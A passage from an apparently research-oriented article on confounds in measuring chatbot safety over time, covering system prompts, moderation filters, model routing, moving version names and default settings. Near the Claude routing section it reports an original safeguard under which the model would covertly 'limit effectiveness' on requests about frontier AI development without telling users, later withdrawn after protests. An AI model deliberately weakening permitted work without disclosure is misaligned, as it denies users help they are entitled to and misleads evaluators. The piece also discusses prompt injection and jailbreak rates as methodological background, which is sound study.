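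Breunig also found that the search instructions changed. The Fable 5 prompt recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for medium tasks and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt recommends as many calls as a good answer needs. The change could affect how many sources Claude consults, and therefore how accurate its answers are, but the evidence for it comes only from leaks.

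### What official rules ask for

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most extensive written requirements. Under Measure 7.1, signatories specify in a Model Report how they intend a model to operate. The specification must include the model's principles, how the model should rank them, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

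The Model Report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and Measure 7.1 does not require the developer to publish it, so a company could comply in full without telling outside researchers anything new. The measure also refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, although a chat app may use several versions on the same day.

Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out how US federal agencies should make sure that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for other agencies. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

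Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency decides it needs more information, it may also request system prompts and ask about safety filters, and about prompts or filters added by a reseller that did not develop the model.

Vendors give any prompts they supply to the agency buying the model, and Vought's memorandum does not require anyone to publish them. The memorandum, dated 11 December 2025, expires after two years unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. Still, it suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. An agency that did so could compile a more complete history of a product than any outside researcher has.

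### Reasons for and against disclosure

Neumann and colleagues write that developers may keep system prompts private to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and to protect proprietary methods. Secrecy may also stop users from learning exactly what the safety rules are and working around them.

Anthropic publishes its rules but still takes this last risk seriously. Its prompt for Fable 5 instructs Claude not to explain which cues led it to refuse a request on child-safety grounds, because an explanation would teach people how to rephrase the request.

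One reason to publish system prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that outside experts otherwise have difficulty checking a company's safety claims or repeating its results. Users may also mistake an effect of the prompt for a property of the model. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. In an X post that is no longer available, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do."

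Patsakis and colleagues looked for defences against prompt injection in a subset of their collection. They found at least one in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, and most of these companies relied only on an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Most of the texts were leaks, so that instruction had evidently failed in many cases. The collection cannot be used to measure how often the instruction works, because a prompt that never leaked would not be in it.

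Imperfect secrecy about system prompts is probably worse for researchers than for attackers. An attacker can try a leaked prompt and keep whatever works, even if the copy has mistakes. A researcher who wants to know whether a refusal rate changed because of the prompt needs its exact wording, and the dates and conditions under which the developer used it.

### Using a dated log in a study over time

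A log is most informative when the prompt changes but the model's name stays the same, as when Anthropic revised the Haiku 4.5 prompt on 18 January 2026. A researcher with regular test results from claude.ai could check whether they shifted around that date. The researcher could also send the old and new published prompts to the same Haiku 4.5 snapshot through the API to isolate the effect of the new wording.

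At a model launch, researchers can use the log only to suggest explanations for changes in behavior. Suppose a study found Claude Fable 5.1 more likely than Fable 5 to encourage lonely users to keep chatting. The deletion of the paragraph on over-reliance could explain the difference, but training could equally explain it, because the model changed too. Its knowledge cutoff moved from the end of January to the end of June 2026. Running both models with and without the paragraph would help to separate the two effects.

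Researchers can also use old entries to reinterpret earlier findings. Neumann and colleagues point out that, within months, Anthropic's prompts changed from permitting some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic sexual or violent content. Researchers who found more refusals of such requests in the app over that period would have to consider this edit before concluding that the model had become more cautious.

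However, a change in a prompt's text does not prove that the model's behaviour changed. The Claude 3.7 prompt contained instructions for counting letters and for spotting altered versions of well-known puzzles, and Anthropic removed both for Claude 4. An O'Reilly article reports that Claude still counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly without the instruction. Willison found the same for Claude Sonnet 4, both on claude.ai and through the API. The model failed an altered riddle in both places, and restoring the old puzzle instruction did not fix this without repeated prodding. Removing the instructions therefore made little difference, because the model no longer needed the counting instruction and the puzzle instruction no longer worked on its own.

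The absence of a new entry is even weaker evidence. If a chatbot's refusal rate jumps between two dates and the log contains no edit, the published core prompt is a less likely cause, but the developer may still have changed the tool instructions, a reminder, a filter or the model itself. Researchers can match their Claude tests most closely to the published prompt by turning web search off, but even then Anthropic says only that "some chats" use that text.

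## Moderation filters before and after the model

A chatbot's refusal rate can also change because the developer has adjusted a moderation filter, and even a complete log of system prompts would not show that adjustment.

### How a filter works

A moderation filter checks the user's message (an input filter) or the model's answer (an output filter). Typically, a classifier first scores the text for each of several categories of harm, and the software compares the scores with a threshold. The software then blocks the text, replaces it with a stock message, flags it or lets it pass.

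Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for companies that use Gemini through Google's cloud service, describes a filter that scores an answer for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each category gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. The filter then converts each score to a level of negligible, low, medium or high.

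In the example, the answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content, which counts as high, and 0.43 for severity, which counts as medium. The customer can choose to block only high scores, medium and high scores, or everything from low upwards, and any of these settings would block this answer. The filter deletes the text and returns the scores with "SAFETY" as the reason, but gives the model no feedback about the block.

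A lower threshold stops more harmful text, but also more harmless text. Results also depend on whether the filter uses the probability of harm, its severity, or both. Google's *Safety settings* guide for the Gemini API compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may have a higher probability of being unsafe, but many people would consider the second more severe. The Gemini API uses only probability, while the cloud service uses both probability and severity by default. If an answer has a low probability of harm but a high severity, a filter set to block only high scores would pass it on the Gemini API and block it on the cloud service.

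Some filters only classify text and leave the developer to decide what to do with it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can call separately from the main model, returns a confidence score and a yes-or-no label for each category, as Fasching and Lelkes (2025) describe in *Model-Dependent Moderation*.

### Telling a block from a refusal

A filter may block an answer in which the model complied in full, which can look to the user like a refusal written by the model.

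*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) compared what five Chinese chat services showed on screen with what their servers sent to the browser. When the researchers asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen who leads China, the server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only an error message warning about inappropriate content.

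Filtering was harder to detect in other services. DeepSeek's input filter could block a question without any warning on screen, and the researchers had to check the network traffic to distinguish this from a refusal by the model. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, sometimes cut off an answer and added a one-sentence refusal that looked like part of the reply. Someone who classified these services' responses from screenshots would have attributed the filters' refusals to the models.

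API responses usually make the difference clearer. The last column of the table describes Gemini on Google's cloud service.

| What happened | In a chat app | In the API response |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | An ordinary reply that declines the request | Text, with the finish reason "STOP" |
| An input filter blocked the message | A stock message or an error, and no answer | No answer, and a reason for blocking the prompt |
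| An output filter blocked the answer | A partial answer that disappears, or a stock message | No text, and a finish reason such as "SAFETY" |
| A filter scored the text without blocking it | The answer, sometimes with a warning | The answer, with its scores |

Google's newer Interactions API separates these cases less clearly. It returns an error when a filter blocks something, and the error code "safety" can refer to either the input or the response. A researcher can't tell from that code alone whether the model had begun to comply.

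Researchers also need to save these signals. In Google's sample code, the text of a blocked answer is empty. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, filters block 40, the model refuses 54 and the user receives 6 harmful answers, a rate of 6%. A script that discards empty responses would report 6 out of 60, or 10%.

If a block is counted as the model's own answer, the score reflects the filter as well as the model. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), models answered yes or no to whether posts from the social network Bluesky needed moderation. When Microsoft Azure's or Google's content filter blocked a post, the researchers recorded a "yes". This is reasonable for measuring how well the whole service detects harmful posts, but it doesn't isolate the model's performance.

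### Which filters are on by default

Developers who use an API can turn off some filters but not others. On Gemini, they cannot turn off the protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. They can adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

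OpenAI's moderation endpoint is optional, but the company also runs its own risk checks on API requests. Anthropic runs safety classifiers around its API models, and Microsoft's Azure filters check both prompts and answers.

The companies explain less about their consumer apps. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines moderation policies collected in late 2024 for 14 consumer AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The policies described in some detail what users may not do, but usually lacked specifics on how moderation worked in practice.

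Google's default filter settings have changed between generations of Gemini, and this alone could create a false trend. In July 2024, according to Google's guide, the Gemini API blocked any prompt or answer with a medium or high probability of harm by default. On 24 September 2024, Google released Gemini-1.5-Pro-002 and Gemini-1.5-Flash-002. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced that the adjustable filters would not apply to these versions by default. Google now lists the default as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

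Suppose a research team tested an older and a newer version of Gemini through the API with the safety settings left at their defaults. If both models complied with 8% of harmful requests and the old default filter blocked half of those answers, the team would record a rise from 4% to 8%. It might report that Gemini had become half as safe, although both models complied at the same rate. A team studying mistaken refusals could make the opposite error and praise the new model for answering harmless questions that the old filter had blocked.

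Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick wrote that the new models in the September 2024 release also refused less often themselves. Both changes would have raised the number of answers, and a test with default settings could not have separated their effects.

Setting the same threshold for both versions helps, but it doesn't guarantee the same filter. Google Cloud does not update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, but it may use different ones for a future model. On Google's cloud forum, the user ChrisMICDUP reported that the same code and message received different safety ratings from the 001 and 002 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that every rating from 002 was low or negligible. A reply suggested that the filter had probably changed. This is one user's experience with one message, but it fits Google's description.

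Google Cloud has also changed how it applies the threshold. For models older than Gemini 1.5, it used only the probability score by default, and it now uses severity too. The "Block only high" setting can therefore work differently for two generations of models, even when the researcher sets it explicitly.

The documentation can also mislead. In November 2025, one paragraph of Google's guide still described the old default, while another said newer stable models blocked nothing unless the developer chose a threshold. Researchers are safer setting every threshold themselves and recording the settings with their results.

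To compare the models alone, researchers can turn off the adjustable filters for both versions, although the permanent protections remain. On Google's cloud service, the "Off" setting also removes the filter scores. "Block none" lets all the text through but still returns the scores, so a researcher could see both what the model wrote and what a filter would have stopped. Google restricts access to "Block none" for some models.

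### Combining the model and the filter

Two probabilities determine how often users receive harmful answers:

harmful answers shown = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given compliance)

"Complies" means the model would write a harmful answer if no filter intervened. "Misses" means neither the input filter nor the output filter stops the exchange.

Suppose the old version of a chatbot complies with 8% of harmful requests and its filter misses half of the resulting answers. Users receive harmful answers to 0.08 × 0.50 = 4% of harmful requests. The new version complies with 12%, but its filter misses only a quarter, so users receive harmful answers to 0.12 × 0.25 = 3%. The app has become safer for its users even though the model itself complies with more harmful requests.

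If each filter missed the same share of both models' harmful answers, the four possible combinations would give these results:

| | Old filter (misses 50%) | New filter (misses 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (complies with 8%) | 4% | 2% |
| New model (complies with 12%) | 6% | 3% |

Changing only the model would have raised the rate from 4% to 6%, but the new filter brought it below 4%. A company that built its own product on the new model without the developer's filter would face the full 12% rate.

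The second probability has to be conditional on compliance because an output filter also checks refusals and passes almost all of them. Out of 1,000 harmful requests to the old version, the model refuses 920 and complies with 80. The filter passes all 920 refusals and 40 of the harmful answers, or 96% of everything it checks. Multiplying the 8% compliance rate by 96% gives 7.7%, almost double the true figure of 4%.

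A filter's score on a standard benchmark can lead to an underestimate of how many harmful answers get past it. The model and the filter may both do well on blatant requests and fail on subtle ones. A filter that misses only 10% of harmful texts in a benchmark might miss half of the harmful answers a particular model writes, because the model has already refused the easy cases. If 8% of the model's answers are harmful before filtering, the benchmark figure would give an estimate of 0.8% after filtering, when the actual rate is 4%.

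A filter's miss rate can change when only the model changes. If a new model's harmful answers are more explicit, the same filter may catch more of them. A fall in the miss rate from 50% to 25% could come from a better filter, answers that are easier to detect, or both. Running the old model's saved answers through the new filter would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why the miss rate varies

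Output filters can also give different results from one run to the next. Ablove and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen between 9 and 16 March 2025. With three experts on information controls in China, they wrote 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 versions to each service five times. The table shows how many of the 240 each service blocked at least once.

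| Service | Questions blocked, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five runs. The output filters were much less consistent. They blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of those questions had an answer blocked in every run. Filters that react to particular names or topics would produce this pattern, because the question stays the same from run to run while the model's answer varies.

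Researchers who ask each question only once could easily mistake this variation for a change between versions. If an output filter blocks the answer to a question in 60% of runs, one test of each version will give different results 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if the developer has changed nothing.

DeepSeek answered without a block 22.4% of the time when it completed a web search and 88.3% of the time when it skipped the search. Searching may have brought sensitive material into the answer, but the service may also have searched more often for questions that were already likely to be blocked. Ablove and colleagues did not assign searches at random, so their figures can't separate these two explanations. Blocking also varied by language, as Qwen's input filter blocked largely different questions in English than in Chinese.

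These filters enforce Chinese censorship rules, so their block rates are weak evidence about safety filters in ChatGPT or Claude. The difference in consistency is more likely to apply to other systems, because any output filter checks text that varies between runs.

Replacing one classifier with another can by itself have a large effect. Fasching and Lelkes gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems that can detect hate speech, including moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, general models such as GPT-4o, and Google's Perspective API. Most sentences combined one of 125 groups of people with one of 55 hateful phrases and, usually, a call to exclude or harm the group. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for the Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint.

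Two filters with different average scores could still make the same decisions, because the systems use different scales and a developer could choose a higher threshold for the one with higher scores. But the gap between targets also differed between systems. OpenAI's endpoint gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814 and similar sentences about "woke people" 0.417, while Mistral's gave them 0.970 and 0.943. Changing the threshold might therefore not make the two systems block the same sentences.

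If a developer switched from one of these classifiers to the other, results might change a lot on a benchmark with many sentences about political groups, and much less on one about religious groups. The study tested tools available to developers, not the private filters in chat apps, and its short, formulaic sentences are unlike most chatbot answers. Still, it shows that knowing an app has a hate-speech filter is not enough to predict what the filter will block.

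### ChatGPT and Gemini in the app and through the API

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether chat apps and APIs moderate content differently. They wrote 100 sensitive questions and statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other subjects such as violence and drugs. They sent each one to both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once in the web app and once through the API. One researcher in California collected all 400 answers within a week in October 2025.

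GPT-4o then compared the two answers to each statement and chose the more "moderated" one, or judged them equal. The paper's abstract reports that the apps moderated 18% of answers for both products, against 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for OpenAI's. These figures are not the share of answers that each route refused or blocked. They are the share of pairs in which GPT-4o found that route's answer the more restrictive of the two. Two human annotators and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same comparison, with very different results:

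| Judge | Gemini app more moderated | Gemini API more moderated | ChatGPT app more moderated | OpenAI API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

All three found the apps more restrictive on balance, which is some evidence of a real difference, but they disagreed greatly about its size. The human annotators, both authors of the paper, saw no difference in moderation in 90 of the 100 Gemini pairs and 96 of the 100 ChatGPT pairs. Claude agreed with the humans on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

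Lipphardt and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For judgments of moderation, kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 across all pairs of judges, so the judges evidently had different ideas of what counts as moderation.

GPT-4o's results could also be due to chance. If the app and the API were equally likely to give the more restrictive answer, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. Claude's results are far too lopsided to be due to chance, but they depend on a judge that agreed poorly with the humans.

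A fourth method, a classifier that labelled each answer separately, marked 82% of the app answers and 58% of the API answers as moderated. This seems to support the main finding, but the whole gap came from ChatGPT, at 86% in the app and 26% through the API. Gemini's rate was lower in the app (78%) than through the API (89%).

Even if the apps were more restrictive, filters may not be the reason. The judges' instructions defined moderation to include extra warnings and less detail, as well as refusals. When asked about depictions of the prophet Muhammad, for example, the Gemini app gave prominent warnings about religious sensitivities, while the API gave a detailed history. A blocking filter would have removed the answer, so a system prompt or another setting is a more plausible explanation for the warnings.

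The lengths of the answers also suggest causes other than filtering. Gemini's answers were longer through the API, averaging 2,333 characters against 1,746 in the app. ChatGPT's were about twice as long in the app, at 2,752 characters against 1,389. Lipphardt and colleagues inferred that the companies used different generation settings for the app and the API, not just a filter on the finished text.

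The instructions also differed between the app and the API. The researchers used the same introductory sentence in both, but it was a system prompt in the API and part of the user's message in the app, which also added its own hidden system prompt. The study included no harmless statements for comparison, so it can't show whether the apps were more cautious only on sensitive subjects or wrote differently about everything.

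Filters remain a possible cause of the difference between Gemini's app and its API. The researchers left the API's safety settings at their defaults, so the adjustable filters did not block anything for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If similar filters were switched on in the app, they would have made the app more restrictive. But the researchers could not observe the app's filters, and they acknowledge that an outside test cannot identify what caused the difference.

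The Gemini test has also become harder to repeat. Since 1 December 2026, Google's API has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements.

### DeepSeek on a local machine and through its API

Models with downloadable weights allow a closer comparison, because researchers can run the model themselves without the developer's filters. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues did this with the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study of 15 models. They sent sensitive statements in 13 languages to DeepSeek's API from 12 countries, and to a copy of the model on their own servers.

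They distinguished hard moderation from soft moderation. Hard moderation meant a complete refusal, including an empty response or an error message. Soft moderation meant an answer that was evasive, incomplete, misleading or full of warnings.

| DeepSeek V3 | Soft moderation | Hard moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API | 26.8% | 3.5% |
| On the researchers' servers | 23.2% | 4.0% |

According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, the local copy moderated more than the API, but the detailed results indicate the opposite. On statements about religion in China, the API moderated 41.4% of answers and the local copy about 24%.

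Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the online version may have additional safety layers. A filter that blocks answers is unlikely to explain the overall gap, because blocked answers would have counted as hard moderation, which was slightly less common through the API. Hidden instructions or a filter that replaces answers with milder ones could produce more soft moderation. Different sampling settings could also do so, since the researchers used each system's defaults and did not match them.

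The study did not include DeepSeek's chat site, where Ablove and colleagues found both input and output filters earlier the same month. Researchers therefore could not have determined from the API or local results how often the site's users received an answer.

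## Model routing, moving version names, tools and default settings

A router determines which model writes each answer, so two people who send the same message to the same chat app may get answers from different models.

### Routing in ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from users, including when they switched models by hand, so its choices could shift while both models stayed the same. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of the models answered instead.

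The two main models differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's test on non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of the prompts and the reasoning model to 0.5%. If the router sent a share r of such prompts to the reasoning model, and picked them at random, the overall rate would be

r × 0.5% + (1 − r) × 6.6%

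Raising r from 10% to 40% would cut the rate from 6.0% to 4.2%. GPT-5 would then appear safer in a before-and-after test, although OpenAI had retrained neither model.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT's routing would soon extend to some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress. ChatGPT would send these to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

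By late September OpenAI was testing the router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that the app did not otherwise tell users about a switch. A researcher who selected GPT-4o and entered a message about suicide could therefore have received an answer from GPT-5 and recorded it under GPT-4o.

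OpenAI has changed the routing several times since. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, kept an automatic mode that chose a model for each query, as Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. On 11 December, OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to the reasoning model automatically, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A hard question from a free account might therefore have gone to the reasoning model in early December but, by default, to the fast model a few weeks later.

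### Routing of risky requests in Claude

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a router that responds to risk. Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and flagged requests may go to an older Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar arrangements for the newer Opus models. The table shows which model answers a flagged request in the apps.

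| Model the user selected | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology with possible harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 (no switch) |

Suppose researchers compare Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 on claude.ai, using questions about virology. Whenever the classifier flags a question sent to Opus 5.5, Opus 5 answers it instead. For those questions, the researchers would be comparing Opus 5 with itself and would find no change, even if Opus 5.5 would have responded differently.

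A switch also affects later messages, because the conversation stays on the older model until the user changes it back. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so the same question may trigger a switch in one account and not in another. Claude shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it, but researchers who save only the text of the answer would lose this information.

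The replacement model can change too. In June 2026, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, and by September they went to Opus 5. Anthropic also updated the biology classifier, in its own apps and API on 6 August and later on other companies' cloud platforms. Biology tests of "Fable 5" run in June and September could give different results for either reason.

Under one of Fable 5's original safeguards, described in its system card, Claude would identify requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). After AI researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. Under the original policy, an evaluator could have mistaken a deliberately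 weakened answer for the limit of the model's ability.

### Why a single API call cannot reproduce a router

The result of a test on an app with a router is a weighted average:

S = r₁S₁ + r₂S₂ + … + rₙSₙ

Here rₖ is the share of messages that the router sends to model k, and Sₖ is that model's result on those messages. An API test that names one model measures only that model, and it uses all the test messages, including those the router would have sent elsewhere. Testing every model separately would not solve this, because outsiders don't know which model the router would choose for each message from a given account on a given day.

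With GPT-5, the mismatch between the API and ChatGPT could be large. OpenAI's system card lists the reasoning model and two smaller versions of it as available through the API, whereas the fast model answered most questions in ChatGPT. A jailbreak test of the reasoning model through the API would have made GPT-5 look safer than ChatGPT users would usually have found it.

Claude's API can behave more like the app, but only if the caller sets it up that way. By default, a flagged API request to Fable 5 returns a refusal rather than an answer from another model (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A comparison could therefore count the same virology question as refused through the API but answered in the app, where Opus wrote the answer.

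Callers can ask the API to retry flagged requests on another model. Later turns in the conversation may then go straight to that model, with no marker in the text. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to check the usage record, which lists the model that handled each attempt. A script that records only the requested model would attribute answers from Opus to Fable 5.

A refusal by the model itself and a block by a classifier also have the same stop reason, "refusal". An extra field usually names the classifier that blocked the request, but it can be empty.

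### Version names that move

Even without a router, a product name can refer to different weights on different dates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (27 October 2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model, both called GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October version, and reported that this version gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour.

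The addendum's main tests use a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. The conversations resemble real ChatGPT use, cover several languages and often have many turns. Another language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's content policy. For this update, OpenAI added a set on signs of delusions, psychosis or mania and a set on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It ran both on the August model retrospectively.

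| Test set | 15 August model | 3 October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Sexual content, exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The failure rate fell by about 90% on the mental health set, from 72.7% to 7.4%, and by less than half on the two self-harm sets. The 65–80% figure must therefore come from a different calculation, which the addendum does not explain.

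OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The August model's 73% failure rate on mental health therefore applies to these difficult cases, not to all conversations on the subject. The addendum gives no sample sizes, so the small drop on extremism may be noise, as may the fall in accuracy from 0.46 to 0.44 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

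Still, the two large gains are too big to ignore. A study that tested "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" in August and another that tested it in late October could have reached opposite conclusions about its responses to delusional users, and both could have been right. In one independent test, the result did reverse between August and October.

The routing changed on the same day as the model. Until 3 October, ChatGPT sent some sensitive messages to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that the new GPT-5 Instant handled these messages as well as the reasoning model, and that the router would now send them to Instant for faster replies. Some distressed users therefore moved from the reasoning model to the new Instant without ever using the August version for those messages. Their experience may have improved much less than the addendum's scores suggest.

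A provider can also release and withdraw an update between two tests. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Researchers who tested o4-mini only before and after that period would have missed the problem, and those who tested only during it might have thought the problem was permanent.

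Aliases create the same uncertainty in the API. OpenAI released "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" on 3 March 2026 and, despite the version number in the name, pointed it to a newer model on 16 March. The OpenAI model page for the current alias, "chat-latest", lists no dated snapshot that a researcher could use to keep the model fixed.

One name can refer to two models on the same day. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but not in Codex or in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). To identify which model they had tested, a researcher would have needed to record where they used it, as well as its name and the date.

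### Tools, memory and default settings

#### Web search

ChatGPT has web search on by default, while many API requests do not use it. This can affect how large an improvement appears. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, with browsing on, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims with errors was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast model than for GPT-4o. On SimpleQA without web access, the error rate fell by only about 10%, from 0.52 to 0.47. The questions also differed, so search may not explain the whole gap.

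The app and the API are not equivalent even when search is turned on in both. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API. They measured the overlap between the webpages cited in two answers as the number of pages the answers shared divided by the number of distinct pages cited across the two. The overlap averaged 17–18% when both answers came from ChatGPT or both came from the API, and 10.9% when one came from each. Much of the variation was therefore random, but the app and the API also seem to have searched differently.

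#### Memory and personalisation

When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, it offered stronger personalisation first to Plus and Pro users on the web, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Other plans were to get it later. In the meantime, two users of the same model could have had different amounts of personal information in their conversations.

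The possible harm is serious, but the evidence here is only an allegation. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A test in a fresh account would not reproduce such a case. Researchers would need the user's memories and earlier conversations, and even then could not load them into the API in the exact form ChatGPT uses.

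#### Reasoning effort

Default reasoning settings have changed between versions in OpenAI's API. GPT-5 used "medium" effort by default, GPT-5.1 used "none", and GPT-5.5 returned to "medium". Researchers who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 without choosing a setting would have compared a model that reasoned before answering with one that did not. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept "none", so researchers cannot match it to GPT-5.1's default.

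OpenAI also adjusts the reasoning time in ChatGPT after release. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the reasoning time for GPT-5.2 Thinking's Standard and Light settings, and accidentally did the same for Extended. It cut Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. Anyone who tested Extended while it was reduced got less reasoning than the same setting gave before or after. OpenAI gave no figures for the effect on safety.

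#### Sampling temperature

If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In a simplified case, a model has two possible first words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If their probabilities are 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the probability of starting the harmful answer falls to 1.2% at 0.5 and rises to 25% at 2. At 0, the model always refuses.

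Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable, but this can hide harmful answers that users would sometimes see. They also can't always match the temperature across versions, because some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't let the caller set it.

#### Subscription plan

In August 2026, Plus and Pro users had GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI was moving Free and Go users to the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. If 10% of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses contained errors, the rates would be 3.2% for Sol and 3.8% for Luna. The difference between plans was small compared with the difference between versions, but a study that used a free account for one version and a paid account for the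 other could not separate the two.

In OpenAI's early measurements, sycophancy in real conversations was 69% lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The two groups may have asked for different things, so this gap does not show that the plans caused the difference.

The plan's usage limits can also change the model during a test. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, which the menu did not list as an option. A researcher who sent hundreds of prompts from one account could have tested the large model on the first part of a benchmark and the small one on the rest.

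#### Features that exist only in the app

The ChatGPT app has a section for personal health questions, called Health in ChatGPT, which has no equivalent in the API. Users can connect the section to their medical records, and OpenAI reports giving the models behind it dedicated health training.

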